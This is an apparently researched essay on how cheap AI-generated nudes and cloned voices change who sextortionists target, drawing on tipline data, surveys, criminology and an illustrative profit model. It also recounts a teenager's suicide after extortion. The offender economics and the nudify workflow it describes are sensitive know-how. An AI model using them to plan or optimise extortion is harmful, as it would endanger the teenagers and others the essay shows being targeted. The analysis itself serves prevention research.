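# How cheap synthetic media changes who gets targeted by extortion

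## Extortion, synthetic media and how victims are counted

Extortion is the crime of getting money or something else of value from a person by threatening to harm them. The threat works only if the extortionist has leverage, such as a compromising photograph, a secret, or a relative who seems to be in danger. Sexual images have long served as leverage, but until recently an offender usually had to obtain a real one. Offenders can now fake one using synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered. Nudify tools turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, and voice cloning generates speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. Both can produce deepfakes, in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did or said.

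One view is that anyone with a public photo or voice recording is now a target, if an offender can make leverage from a profile picture. Another is that extortionists still pick their victims, because a fake is only worth making if the person is reachable, frightened and able to pay. Fakes may also weaken the threat as they become common, since victims can then dismiss any picture as false. The evidence on these views comes mostly from a few surveys and reporting systems, which differ in whom they cover and whom they miss.

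### Kinds of extortion

Sextortion is the threat to release sexual images of someone unless they meet a demand. In financial sextortion, the offender wants money or something with monetary value, such as a gift card, and is more often a stranger. Other offenders want more images, sexual contact, or control over the victim's life. In RMIT University's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*, Nicola Henry, a researcher at the Melbourne university, describes partners and former partners who threaten to share pictures to keep someone in a relationship or stop them seeking an intervention order. The two types can overlap. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, reports in *Sexually Coerced Extortion* that some offenders force girls to record sexual material to order, and that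 this material often ends up on sale.

Some extortionists have no compromising material. Henry mentions scammers who lead people to believe that they have evidence of visits to pornographic sites. The familiar version is a bluffing email, whose sender needs only the recipient's address. Even before image generators existed, extortionists needed only a believable claim to have such material.

Virtual kidnapping means demanding ransom for a relative who hasn't been kidnapped. Unlike the other kinds, it involves two people on the victim's side: the relative the caller falsely says is in danger, and the person who would pay.

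### The stage that synthetic media changes

Extortion has four stages. The offender reaches a person, gains leverage over them, makes the threat, and collects payment or whatever else they demanded.

*Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on forensic investigation, compares an invented sextortion case with and without generative AI. Without AI, two people meet on a dating platform, move to a messaging app and exchange explicit pictures, and then one of them demands money. With AI, the offender needs a reference photo and a way to contact the victim, and no longer needs the exchange of pictures. As far as Wyss and her co-authors know, the way offenders demand payment has not changed. They built the scenarios from earlier research and reported cases and did not count anything, so the comparison shows what an offender can now skip, but not how often offenders skip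 it.

Synthetic media mainly changes the second stage, getting leverage over the victim. It also shortens the first, because a single message to a public account can replace a long conversation. The offender must still find someone, frighten them and get paid. The same is true of virtual kidnapping, where a cloned voice supplies the leverage but the caller still has to find a relative and collect the ransom. In a bluffing email, the sender can now back an empty claim with a fake picture.

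### What makes someone a suitable target

Criminologists often use routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, to study who becomes a victim. Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen steeply after the Second World War while many of the economic conditions blamed for crime had improved. They looked at changes in ordinary life rather than at offenders' motives. A textbook chapter, *Environmental Criminology*, quotes their definition of routine activities as "recurrent and prevalent activities which provide for basic population and individual needs", such as going to work or school, seeing friends or running errands. As people spent more of the day away from home, they left houses empty and met more strangers. Household goods also became lighter and easier to carry off.

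On this theory a crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Remove any one of the three elements and the crime does not happen. A guardian can be a police officer, but Cohen and Felson had in mind mostly neighbours, relatives and passers-by. They thought that a target's suitability depended on four things:

- **Value** is what the offender stands to gain, whether the gain is material or symbolic.
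- **Inertia** is whatever makes the target hard to take or overcome. For a television set that is weight; for a person it is the capacity to resist.
- **Visibility** is whether the offender can see that the target exists.
- **Access** is whether the offender can get to it.

*Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), a report by Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, shows how this works online. In its most common case, a stranger posing as another young person contacts a teenage boy, persuades him to share sexual images, and threatens to send them to his family, friends or followers unless he pays. The offender's motive is money. The boy's value depends on how much he can pay and how badly he wants the images to stay private. His profile makes him, and perhaps his friends, visible. The offender has access to him because his inbox is open to strangers. His inertia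 is anything that would help him resist, such as refusing to send a picture, ignoring the threat, or knowing that other boys have been through the same thing.

A parent, a friend, the platform or the payment company could act as a guardian. But the conversation is private, and Thorn's analysts found offenders setting deadlines and demanding constant replies, which leaves a child little time to look for help. Wyss and colleagues argue that dating apps also remove the bystanders who might deter an offender, while gathering many potential victims in one place.

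If the boy refused to send a picture, the offender could once usually do no more than bluff. Now the offender can make the threat with a fake nude, which removes part of the boy's inertia and makes an ordinary photo of his face matter more. His money, his open inbox and the parent in the next room have not changed.

The theory fits online crime imperfectly. Cohen and Felson wrote about offenders and targets who meet physically, but an extortionist and a victim may live in different countries and never be awake at the same time. The platform is also both the place where the crime happens and one of the guardians against it. Cohen and Felson took the supply of motivated offenders as given, so their theory is little help in determining whether cheap tools draw new people into extortion.

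### Five sources of evidence

Thorn's 2024 study uses data from the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for child sexual exploitation run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* uses records from Report Remove, a UK service for children. The other three sources are surveys: Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025); *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (2025), by Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues for the Australian Institute of Criminology (AIC); and *Sextortion* (2024), by Henry and Rebecca Umbach of Google. All five concern sexual images, and none measures virtual kidnapping.

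| Source | People covered | Period | How a case enters the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, CyberTipline study | Minors, in any country | Two-week windows, four a year, August 2020 to August 2023 | A company or member of the public files a report, and analysts identify it as sextortion |
| IWF, Report Remove | Under-18s in the UK | Since June 2021 | A child submits an image or link, and the child's comments or the image itself point to extortion |
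| Thorn, youth survey | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the US | 27 September to 7 October 2024 | A respondent reports a threat that came before the age of 18 |
| Wolbers and colleagues | 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia | Mid-2024 | A respondent reports a demand backed by a threat, at any age so far |
| Henry | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Mid-2023 | A respondent reports at least one threat to share intimate images |

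The sampled windows of CyberTipline data held more than 15 million reports of all kinds. Thorn's team began with those that NCMEC's analysts had already labelled as sextortion, used machine learning to find further candidates, and checked these by hand. NCMEC had labelled only 44% of the 4,366 sextortion reports found in the 2022 windows. For the last year of data, Thorn estimated 556 financial sextortion reports a week, or at least 28,000 a year. Some of these are inferences, because Thorn counted a report with a vague demand as "likely financial" if it had links to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire. NCMEC's *Where is Sextortion Happening?* (2024) gives a similar count of 26,718 for the calendar year 2023, though the two periods only partly overlap.

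These are counts of reports, so they leave out cases nobody noticed. Thorn found that companies filed 85% of the sextortion reports in the sample, with Instagram filing far more than any other. US law required companies to report child abuse images they knew of, but in those years it set no equivalent duty for sextortion, so the totals depend on how diligently a few firms report. Reports from Instagram and Facebook dipped in the first half of 2023, which Thorn attributes mainly to a growing delay between incidents and reports. The rise in mid-2022 is harder to interpret because NCMEC was warning platforms about financial sextortion then.

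Thorn's analysts also worked from the text of each report, without the attached screenshots or images. About 69% of the reports don't say how the offender got the image, which makes it hard to tell whether the offender's image was real or fake. One child can appear in several reports. The reports don't cover adults, although many victims of financial sextortion are young men. They also miss children who told nobody and whose cases no platform noticed.

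The IWF runs the Report Remove service with Childline, a helpline of the children's charity NSPCC. A child can submit up to 50 images or videos in one report without giving a name. If the material is illegal, IWF analysts turn it into a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets companies recognise copies without seeing the image. In 2025 the service received 1,894 reports and acted on 1,175 of them.

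The IWF labels a case as sextortion only if the child mentions it or the image shows it, for instance through threatening text laid over the picture. Otherwise it counts the case as an ordinary removal request, even if the child was threatened. The label "faked" also depends on the child's account. It means that the child believed the image was fake, and it covers ordinary editing as well as AI, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The service also misses children who have never heard of it, and the IWF thinks its own publicity probably contributed to the growth in reports in 2025.

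A survey can reach people who never sought help, if they join the sample and answer honestly. Thorn recruited 13- to 17-year-olds through their caregivers and required the caregivers' consent. The answers were anonymous, but a teenager who was hiding extortion from a parent may still have hesitated. The survey question covers images "real or fake", so it includes extortion with synthetic images. However, the follow-up questions cover only a victim's first experience, which for a 20-year-old may have happened several years earlier, before nudify tools were common.

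The Australian sample came from commercial panels whose members receive incentives for completing surveys. Quotas kept it close to the population by age, sex and place of residence, and 23.9% of eligible people who were invited completed the survey. Wolbers and her co-authors then dropped respondents they had first contacted through parents, which left the sample 55.6% female. Their opening question does not mention fakes, but they later asked whether the material had been "digitally manipulated", a phrase that also covers ordinary photo editing. Details of the offence come from 220 victims, each of whom gave one set of answers even if they had been extorted several times. The researchers are cautious about extending the results beyond this age group.

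Henry surveys adults, whom the other sources mostly leave out. Her sample is spread evenly over the ten countries and weighted by gender, age, region and population. She expects under-reporting because of the topic. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) appears to use the same survey and places the fieldwork in mid-2023. The survey therefore doesn't capture any effects of better or cheaper image generators since then.

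Estimates from different surveys are hard to compare. Umbach and colleagues point out that some researchers ask about "posting" and others about "sharing", and that respondents may not take "nude" and "intimate" to mean the same thing. A question's position in the survey can also matter. When Thorn asked 9- to 17-year-olds a closely matching question at the end of a 2023 survey, 6% said yes; near the start of the 2024 survey, 20% of 13- to 17-year-olds did. Thorn suspects that both placement and real growth contributed to the increase, and the younger children in the earlier sample must account for some of it. Among adults, Henry found 14.5%, while Pijlman (2026), in *Sextortion Is Common, but Victims Receive Little Support*, found 3.6% in a representative Dutch panel aged 16 to 97. Only a small group of those Dutch victims had sought and received help, which suggests that a tipline can miss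 many cases.

### Why tiplines show boys and surveys often do not

In the CyberTipline sextortion cases where the victim's age and gender were recorded, 90% of victims were boys aged 14 to 17, and boys account for nearly all the extortion reports to Report Remove. But Wolbers and colleagues found no significant difference between young men and young women, and Thorn found hardly any difference between the teenage boys and girls it surveyed.

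Much of the gap arises because surveys and tiplines count different mixes of offences. A survey question about threats covers every kind of sextortion. Boys report more demands for money, girls report more demands for images, and the totals are nearly level. Tiplines mainly record the financial kind. Strangers who extort money send almost identical threats to each victim, which probably makes them easier for platforms to detect. Thorn notes that a girl threatened by a former boyfriend is more likely to go to the local police, if she goes to anyone. NCMEC's tracking of reports from the public also focused on financial sextortion, and Thorn warns that it may have undercounted other kinds.

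A further reason in the UK is that boys often send Report Remove the chat logs or threatening collages that prove extortion, while images of girls more often reach the IWF as web addresses that the public reports or its own analysts find. Those pages may contain no evidence of a threat. A girl whom an offender forced to record herself can therefore be counted as the subject of an abuse image but not as a victim of extortion.

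Male victims in the Australian survey were also more likely than female victims to have been extorted in the previous twelve months (41.5% against 19.1%). A recent wave of extortion against boys will increase tipline reports well before it changes the results of a survey that asks whether people have ever been extorted. A percentage from the CyberTipline or Report Remove therefore describes mostly boys whom strangers have recently extorted for money, while a survey percentage covers people extorted by strangers, partners or schoolmates over several years.

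## The view that anyone with a public photo can now be extorted

Police, child-protection workers and researchers who study image-based abuse have all argued some version of this view. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a study of 20 websites that sell fake nudes, states that "if you have a face, you're a potential target." *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, similarly argues that anyone whose face is available online is automatically at risk of appearing in a fake nude, because most of these services need only an uploaded picture.

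Applied to extortion, the argument runs like this:

1. A stranger who wanted to extort someone with a sexual image used to need the victim's participation, because the image had to come from the victim.
2. A fake needs only an ordinary photo.
3. Nearly everyone has an ordinary photo online.
4. Nearly everyone who is visible online is therefore a suitable target.

Both groups of researchers were writing about everyone who might appear in a fake nude, a larger group than the people someone might extort. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that people who make or request these images often want sexual gratification, power over the woman in the picture, or her public humiliation, none of which requires contacting her.

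Wyss and colleagues argue that the first phase of sextortion, in which the offender obtains an image through an exchange with the victim, is "no longer required". That phase took time. Edwards and Hollely, whom they cite, found that most victims had been in contact with the offender on at least two platforms. Without that phase, the first message a victim receives can be the threat. Wyss and colleagues think synthetic media also widens the pool of offenders, since almost anybody can now make such an image.

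*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) argues that generators let offenders create abuse images of children who have never been abused. Offenders can then use those images to blackmail a child into real exploitation. The usual warning never to send a nude does not protect a child against this. If an offender needs only a public photo, the remaining precaution is to have fewer photos in public. The FBI and Canada's child-exploitation tipline now advise families to limit what they post and to make accounts private.

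### What the FBI and Cybertip.ca have reported

The FBI issued an early official warning, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, on 5 June 2023. By that April it had noticed an "uptick" in sextortion victims who reported fake images or videos, though it gave no figure. The offenders typically demanded money, gift cards or real sexual images of the victim. The FBI wrote that better tools and easily available photos offered "new opportunities for malicious actors to find and target victims".

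The details in the advisory only partly support this view. Offenders took some of the source photos from social media, but they obtained others by asking the victim for them or by recording a video chat. In those cases the offender was already talking to the victim, so the victim's exposure did not depend on a public photo. The FBI did not say how common each method was. The reason for demanding real images is also unclear. Offenders may have used the fake to gain initial leverage while still preferring genuine material, or they may simply have wanted sexual images for themselves.

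In Axios' *How AI is helping scammers target victims in "sextortion" schemes*, published the same month, John Shehan, a senior vice president at NCMEC, said the situation could feel "a bit like the Wild West". John Wilson of the cybersecurity firm Fortra told Axios that deepfakes had existed for years, but the tools had recently become far more powerful and easier to use.

The Canadian tipline Cybertip.ca went further than the FBI in an alert it issued on 5 October 2026 (Cybertip.ca, *Online Harms*). Offenders used to coerce or trick young people into sharing explicit images, but now "they're increasingly bypassing this step", the tipline's staff wrote (quoted in Desai, 2026, *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*). Offenders often needed only a profile picture. Teenagers told the tipline that the source photos came from their posts on popular social and messaging platforms,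 and many of the teenagers had paid.

This is the closest thing to a direct observation of the change that Wyss and her co-authors worked out from invented cases. But the tipline gave no count, so "increasingly" could describe a rise from very few cases to a few, or from some to most. Its parent organisation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), reported in 2024 that the tipline had processed close to 4,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of young people in a year. That figure counts images and videos, many of which may have had nothing to do with extortion. Cybertip.ca also calls it "common" for extortionists to threaten young people with deepfakes, but gives no figure.

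Data from other countries also don't show how common extortion with fake images is. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, received more than 3,300 reports of sexual extortion in 2025 and warned that criminals were increasingly using AI, according to Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator warns of growing AI-powered sextortion threat*, but that total combines real and fake images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI-generated content in blackmail, scams and intimate imagery in the *International AI Safety Report*, and called the harms well documented but the data on how common they are "limited".

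In the same week as the Cybertip.ca alert, police in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan described a more familiar form of sextortion. They had received more than 20 reports of sextortion from children in September 2026, according to *Sask. police alerting parents to be on the lookout for sextortion scams* (Maxwell, 2026). Most commonly, the offender posed as a girl of about the victim's age, won a teenage boy's trust and coerced him into sending intimate images. This is compatible with the Cybertip.ca alert, since a method can spread quickly and still be less common than another. Offenders also still use real images. In August 2026 the FBI was asking victims to report people who steal explicit material from online accounts and leak it.

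A tipline's impression of growth could also be misleading. A teenager who never sent a picture has less to confess to an adult, and so may be more willing to report the extortion. If so, cases with fake images would make up a larger share of reports to Cybertip.ca than of all cases.

### The price of a fake nude

The claim that a fake needs only a photo has much better support. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) recorded what 20 websites offered and charged in July 2024. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue did a larger survey of this kind in early 2026 and compared its results with a 2023 investigation by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks.

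| When | What the researchers recorded | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | Visitors to 34 providers of fake nudes | More than 24 million | Graphika, cited by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| July 2024 | Price per image at one site where people do the work | $20 | Gibson and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Price per image on the cheapest paid plans of 19 automated sites | $0.06 to $1.00, average $0.31 | Gibson and colleagues |
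| December 2025 to March 2026 | Monthly visitors to 181 sites | 40.1 million | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Early 2026 | Usual price per image for users who buy credits | $0.10 to $0.50 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |

The fall from $20 to $0.31 is the fairest measure of how much automation lowered the price, because both figures are for a still image in the same month. Gibson and colleagues also report that people who took commissions on a now-closed forum charged an average of $87.50 for a video, while the nudify websites charged an average of $0.64. That gap is larger, but part of it exists because a commissioned video takes more work than a single picture.

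The skill needed to fake an image has fallen along with the price. A forger once had to know photo editing or pay someone who did, but the user of a nudify tool uploads a photo and can have the result in as little as 15 seconds.

The price of fake nudes barely changed between the 2024 and 2026 studies. They already cost well under a dollar by mid-2024, more than two years before Cybertip.ca warned that offenders were turning to them, so a further drop in price is unlikely to explain any recent growth. The pictures could have become more convincing, or offenders may have needed time to learn the method from one another.

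The visitor figures are a weaker guide. Graphika and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked at different sets of sites, and a person who uses several sites may be counted more than once. More importantly, nobody knows how many of the 40 million monthly visitors intend to extort anyone. The Institute's researchers say they did not try to measure the scale of the harm.

Of the 20 sites in the 2024 study, 19 specialised in undressing women, yet the victims of financial sextortion in tipline records are overwhelmingly teenage boys. The Institute's researchers note that one early tool worked only on female bodies because its developer had trained it on nothing else. Gibson and her co-authors recorded only what the sites advertised, because they thought it unethical to upload anyone's photo, even their own. Their study therefore cannot show how convincing a fake of a boy would be. The low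 prices are well established for pictures of women, but a usable picture of a typical victim may be harder to get than those prices suggest.

### The death of Elijah Heacock

At least one boy received such a picture, according to his parents. He was Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky (Forrester, 2025, *Death of Kentucky teen sparks investigation into possible sextortion scheme*).

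In February 2025 someone sent a teenager a nude picture of himself and demanded $3,000 not to pass it on to his friends and family. The picture was AI-generated, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*. DeKraker writes in *This Teen’s Tragic Story Reminds Us to Protect Our Children from Sextortion* that he paid part of the money and was told it was not enough.

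He died by suicide on 28 February. His parents, Shannon Heacock and John Burnett, had known nothing about the threat. In NewsNation's *Teen dies by suicide after scam involving AI-generated images*, they recount finding the messages on his phone while he was still alive in hospital. Burnett told CBS News that his son "wasn't depressed, he wasn't sad, he wasn't angry". His remark that the offenders "don't need the photos to be real" is a short statement of the view this section examines.

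More than three weeks after his death, investigators were still looking into what part the scheme had played, according to WKMS's *Suicide of Ky. teen investigated as financial sextortion* (2025). His parents said the images were AI-generated, according to NewsNation. The family then campaigned for stronger laws, and by April Kentucky's legislature had passed a bill to make sextortion a felony and require more training on it, NY1 (2025) reported.

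If the parents are right about the picture, an offender was able to threaten their son without first getting a sexual image from him, and the threat was just as dangerous with a fake. The case is strong evidence that this can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often it happens or why the sender chose him. Extortionists were already using real images to threaten teenage boys whose friends and family might see them, so the fake gave the offender a new form of leverage over a familiar kind of victim.

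### Faked images before cheap generators

Cybertip.ca's records are evidence against a strict reading of the argument's premise that a stranger once needed the victim's participation. In 2021, before today's image generators were available to the public, Cybertip.ca warned that offenders were superimposing young people's faces on sexual photos and videos, then demanding money or gift cards. In one report, a person answered a video call from a stranger, who recorded it and edited the person's face into a video of someone engaged in sexual activity.

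That victim had sent no sexual image. Offenders had other methods that did not require the victim's consent. A partner could film someone secretly, a thief could break into an account, and a bluffer could claim to have pictures that did not exist. Wyss and colleagues acknowledge that an offender with enough time and skill could always have made a fake with photo-editing software.

Extorters never strictly needed the victim to participate, but for a stranger, persuading the victim to send a picture was probably the easiest way to get a convincing one. This weaker claim still supports most of the argument, though it implies a more gradual change. The person in the 2021 report had to answer a call. Some of the victims in the FBI's 2023 advisory had supplied an innocent photo or joined a video chat, while others had only posted pictures. By 2026, Cybertip.ca was describing cases that began with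 a profile picture. Each warning describes victims who had to do less than those in the one before, although none of them gives the number of victims of each kind.

### Being visible and being worth a threat

People who hold this view mostly assume that nearly everyone has a public photo. That is reasonable for teenagers and working adults in rich countries, but a photo is of little use to an extortionist who cannot contact the victim. An open social media account provides both photos and a way to send messages. Other sources of photos often lack something an extortionist needs. A young child may appear in a parent's posts without having an account, and a stranger who finds an employee's picture on a company website cannot learn from it whose opinion the employee cares about. The argument applies more accurately to everyone with an account that strangers can see and write to, which is still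 a very large group.

The last step, from being visible to being a suitable target, is the weakest. A cheap fake lowers a person's inertia but doesn't change their value, which is what the offender can expect to get from them. At 31 cents an image, an offender has little reason to be careful about whose photo to use, but still wastes hours when threatening someone who cannot or will not pay. The opposing view starts from this wasted time.

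In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) provide some evidence on whom people choose to depict when making the picture costs almost nothing. They collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from an anonymous message board over 41 days in early 2026 and used an AI model to classify whether each showed a celebrity. The model classified 55.8% as showing someone who was not a celebrity. This figure is approximate, because the model was right for 88 of 100 test images.

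Cui and his co-authors contrast the 2026 figure with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that the targets of sexual deepfakes have shifted from public figures to ordinary people. A large part of the difference may come from the sites' rules, because the site behind the earlier research allowed only celebrities as subjects and the message board had no such rule. Even without the comparison, the 2026 figure shows that a person no longer has to be famous for someone to make a sexual deepfake of them.

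The same study gives a reason to doubt that offenders pick people at random. Cui and his co-authors believe that many users were asking for images of people in their own social circles. If so, these users had someone in mind before they looked for a public photo. Even though the images were free, the board's users still cared who was in them. They were not extorting anyone, however, and a stranger who wants money has different reasons for choosing a victim.

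The number of victims depends mostly on whom offenders approach with fakes. Cybertip.ca writes that offenders are "bypassing" a step, but this change of method can leave the kind of victim much the same. If offenders sent fakes only to the kind of teenage boy they would otherwise have tried to coax, the additional victims would be boys who would have refused to send a picture or stopped replying. Offenders might also save enough time on each boy to approach more of them. The pool would widen to anyone with a public photo only if offenders also began to threaten people they would previously have ignored, such as adults with no interest in talking to strangers online.

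In the cases described so far, extortionists seem to have targeted the same kinds of people as before. The teenagers in the 2026 alert were in the private online spaces where extortionists already looked for victims, and Elijah Heacock resembled the boys in earlier tipline reports. Refusing to send a picture now protects these people less. Whether everyone else with a public photo is now worth approaching depends on how much an extortionist can earn from them.

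## The view that extortionists still choose their victims

An extortionist's time is limited, and a nudify tool doesn't reduce the time spent pressing a victim for money. On this view, offenders will therefore keep looking for people who are likely to answer and pay.

Offenders can choose whom to write to, whose conversation to continue, and whom to press for money. The number of victims depends on which of these stages is counted. Someone who threatens a million people has threatened all of them, even if he then carefully chooses to press only the hundred who answer.

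### Attacks that take effort for each victim

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many of them with little regard for security, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), based on how an attacker's costs grow. The total cost of a scalable attack, such as mass phishing, barely depends on how many people it reaches, while a targeted attack takes effort for each person. Once a phisher has the infrastructure, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

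An attacker who can mass-produce attacks can profit even if the average return is tiny. One who works on people individually reaches far fewer of them and has to earn more from each, which requires targets of above-average value. Herley adds that this value must be visible, so the attacker can tell whom to pick, and concentrated in a few people, because otherwise picking brings little advantage. When both conditions hold, the attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone.

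Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use a dog's name to illustrate how an attack that works on one person can lose money when tried on everyone. Knowing the name may occasionally open the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

Ordinary sextortion is a targeted attack, because the offender has to talk each victim into sending a picture. Sextortion with a fake picture is only partly targeted. Making the picture and sending the opening message may take very little work, but the offender still has to frighten each person who replies and get them to pay.

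Herley's two conditions do not fit extortion well. An offender who demands an amount that a teenager can find does not need a rich victim. People differ more in how frightened they are and how badly they want to keep the matter secret, and a profile offers only clues to these, such as age, sex and a public list of friends. To choose well, an offender needs a way to get people to reveal their fear and their desire for secrecy.

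### Why scammers put off people who will not pay

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) describes one such way. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of the messages named Nigeria as the source of a promised fortune, and another 34% named some other West African country. This looks like a mistake, because many readers already associated Nigeria with fraud, and scammers who invented the rest of the story could just as easily have named a different country.

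Herley's explanation is that sending the first email takes almost no effort, and the work begins when somebody replies. A person who writes back, asks questions for a fortnight and then backs out has taken up many hours of the scammer's time. Herley calls such a person, who takes effort and yields nothing, a false positive. An absurd story discourages most of these people from replying. A more believable email would bring in more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but he argues that it would earn less overall.

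The argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that a share *d* of the population is viable, meaning that they will pay if attacked. Each viable person brings a net gain of *G*, and each attack on anyone else loses *C*. Attacking everyone is then profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people are viable targets, an attacker who targets everyone breaks even only if each success brings in at least 99 times what a failure costs. If failures cost nothing, attacking everyone is profitable as long as somebody is viable. Spam comes close to this case.

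When attacking everyone would lose money, the attacker has to rank people by how promising they look and stop partway down the list. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the attacker ranks a viable person (one who would pay) above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of the population is viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack about 25% of everyone, which catches 82% of the viable people. If only 1% is viable, the attacker does best by attacking 1.6% of everyone, which catches 34% of them. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24, and in sparser populations the reduction can be a thousandfold. When viable people are this rare, most of them escape because the attacker cannot find them without wasting effort on too many others.

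Ranking people well also takes experience, which an attacker can get only from earlier victims. Herley thinks this makes rare kinds of victim especially hard to exploit. An attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds on average once in a thousand tries has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success.

The same difficulty would lead extortionists to prefer groups they already know. Offenders who have spent years threatening teenage boys have learned which approaches boys answer and how much they can pay. Nobody knows as much about, say, retired women threatened with fake nudes, and an offender would have to spend time or money to find out.

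Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* fairly objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may be cheap and familiar to beginners who cannot afford anything better, while a few scammers with other stories earn more. If so, Herley is wrong about why the emails mention Nigeria. His arithmetic still applies to any scam in which false positives take labour to handle, but it shows only what would pay best, which may not be what offenders do.

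*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that scammers screen people. It draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting, a fraud in which a worker builds an affectionate relationship with the victim over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Most were low-level workers, many of them trafficked into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. One described having to find out each person's age, job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, replied rarely, stayed doubtful or showed no emotional attachment.

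This is the screening Herley predicted, done through conversation rather than the wording of an email. But romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the scammers have good reason to be selective before spending weeks on someone. An extortionist who wants $200 by this evening has less to gain from careful questions and will probably ask fewer.

In ordinary sextortion, offenders do much of their screening of victims by asking for a picture. A boy who sends one has shown that he reads messages from strangers and trusts them quickly, and he now has something to hide. An offender who starts with a fake saves the time it takes to get a picture, but knows none of this about the person receiving the threat.

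### What a cheaper fake does to the profit

A small model helps to show when that trade is worthwhile. All its numbers are illustrative; they are not estimates from real cases.

An offender who lures people into sending real images earns, on average, for each person contacted:

profit = *g*(*pV* − *h*) − *a* − *c*

Here *g* is the chance of getting an image, *p* the chance that a threatened person pays, and *V* the payment. Pressing the threat costs *h* in labour, making contact costs *a*, and luring costs *c*, averaged over everyone contacted. Suppose that *p* is 30%, *V* is $200, *h* is $5, *a* is $0.50 and *c* is $4. The expected payment per image is $60, so after $5 of labour each image is worth $55 to the offender. Contact and luring cost $4.50 a person, so luring makes money only if *g* is above about 8%. The offender therefore has a strong reason to look for groups that respond and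 leave the rest alone.

An offender who sends fakes earns:

profit = *s*(*pV* − *h*) − *a* − *f*

The share of people who reply is *s*, and the fake costs *f*. The chance of payment, *p*, now applies only to people who reply. Suppose that 5% reply and 20% of those pay $200. The offender then takes in an average of $2 for each person contacted and has $0.75 in costs besides the fake. If a fake costs $10, the offender loses $8.75 a person. If it costs $0.10, which is within the range that nudify sites charge, the offender makes $1.15 a person.

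| Method | Assumptions | Profit per person contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Luring | 8% send an image | −$0.10 |
| Luring | 20% send an image | $6.50 |
| Faking, $10 an image | 5% reply, 20% of them pay | −$8.75 |
| Faking, $0.10 an image | 5% reply, 20% of them pay | $1.15 |
| Faking, free images | 5% reply, 20% of them pay | $1.25 |
| Faking, $0.10 an image | 2% reply, 5% of them pay | −$0.50 |
| Faking, free images | 2% reply, 5% of them pay | −$0.40 |

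Supporters of the view that everyone is now exposed are right that the fall from $10 to $0.10 makes an unprofitable method profitable. But a further fall to nothing saves only another ten cents. With these numbers, the method is profitable at any price below $1.25. Well below that price, the offender's profit depends mostly on how many people reply, how many of those pay, and how much work each reply takes.

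Profit depends most on how many people pay. Even at ten cents an image, the method loses money if fewer than 8.5% of the people who reply go on to pay. The last two rows describe a less promising group, perhaps adults who ignore strangers and would call the police. Threatening them loses money even when the images are free, because contacting them costs more than it brings in. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that getting AI-made persuasive content in front of people often costs more than generating it.

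Cheap synthetic images widen the pool of targets only where the difficulty of getting an image held offenders back, as it probably did with boys who refused to send one.

The model counts one payment per victim, although some offenders demand more money later, which would raise *V*. It leaves out the risk of arrest and the cost of accounts that platforms shut down. It also assumes that victims are more likely to pay over a real image than a fake one (30% against 20%), which seems plausible, but no source cited so far has tested it. Different values would change the thresholds, but the cost of the image would still matter less as it approached zero.

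Profit is also a poor measure of harm. In the profitable case with ten-cent fakes, 99 of every 100 people threatened pay nothing, but each has received a fake nude of themselves and a threat to publish it. Herley notes that the harm mass attacks do to people who never pay can be many times what the attacker takes from those who do. An offender who selects victims only after people reply may frighten a great many people even if few of them pay.

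### If AI also does the talking

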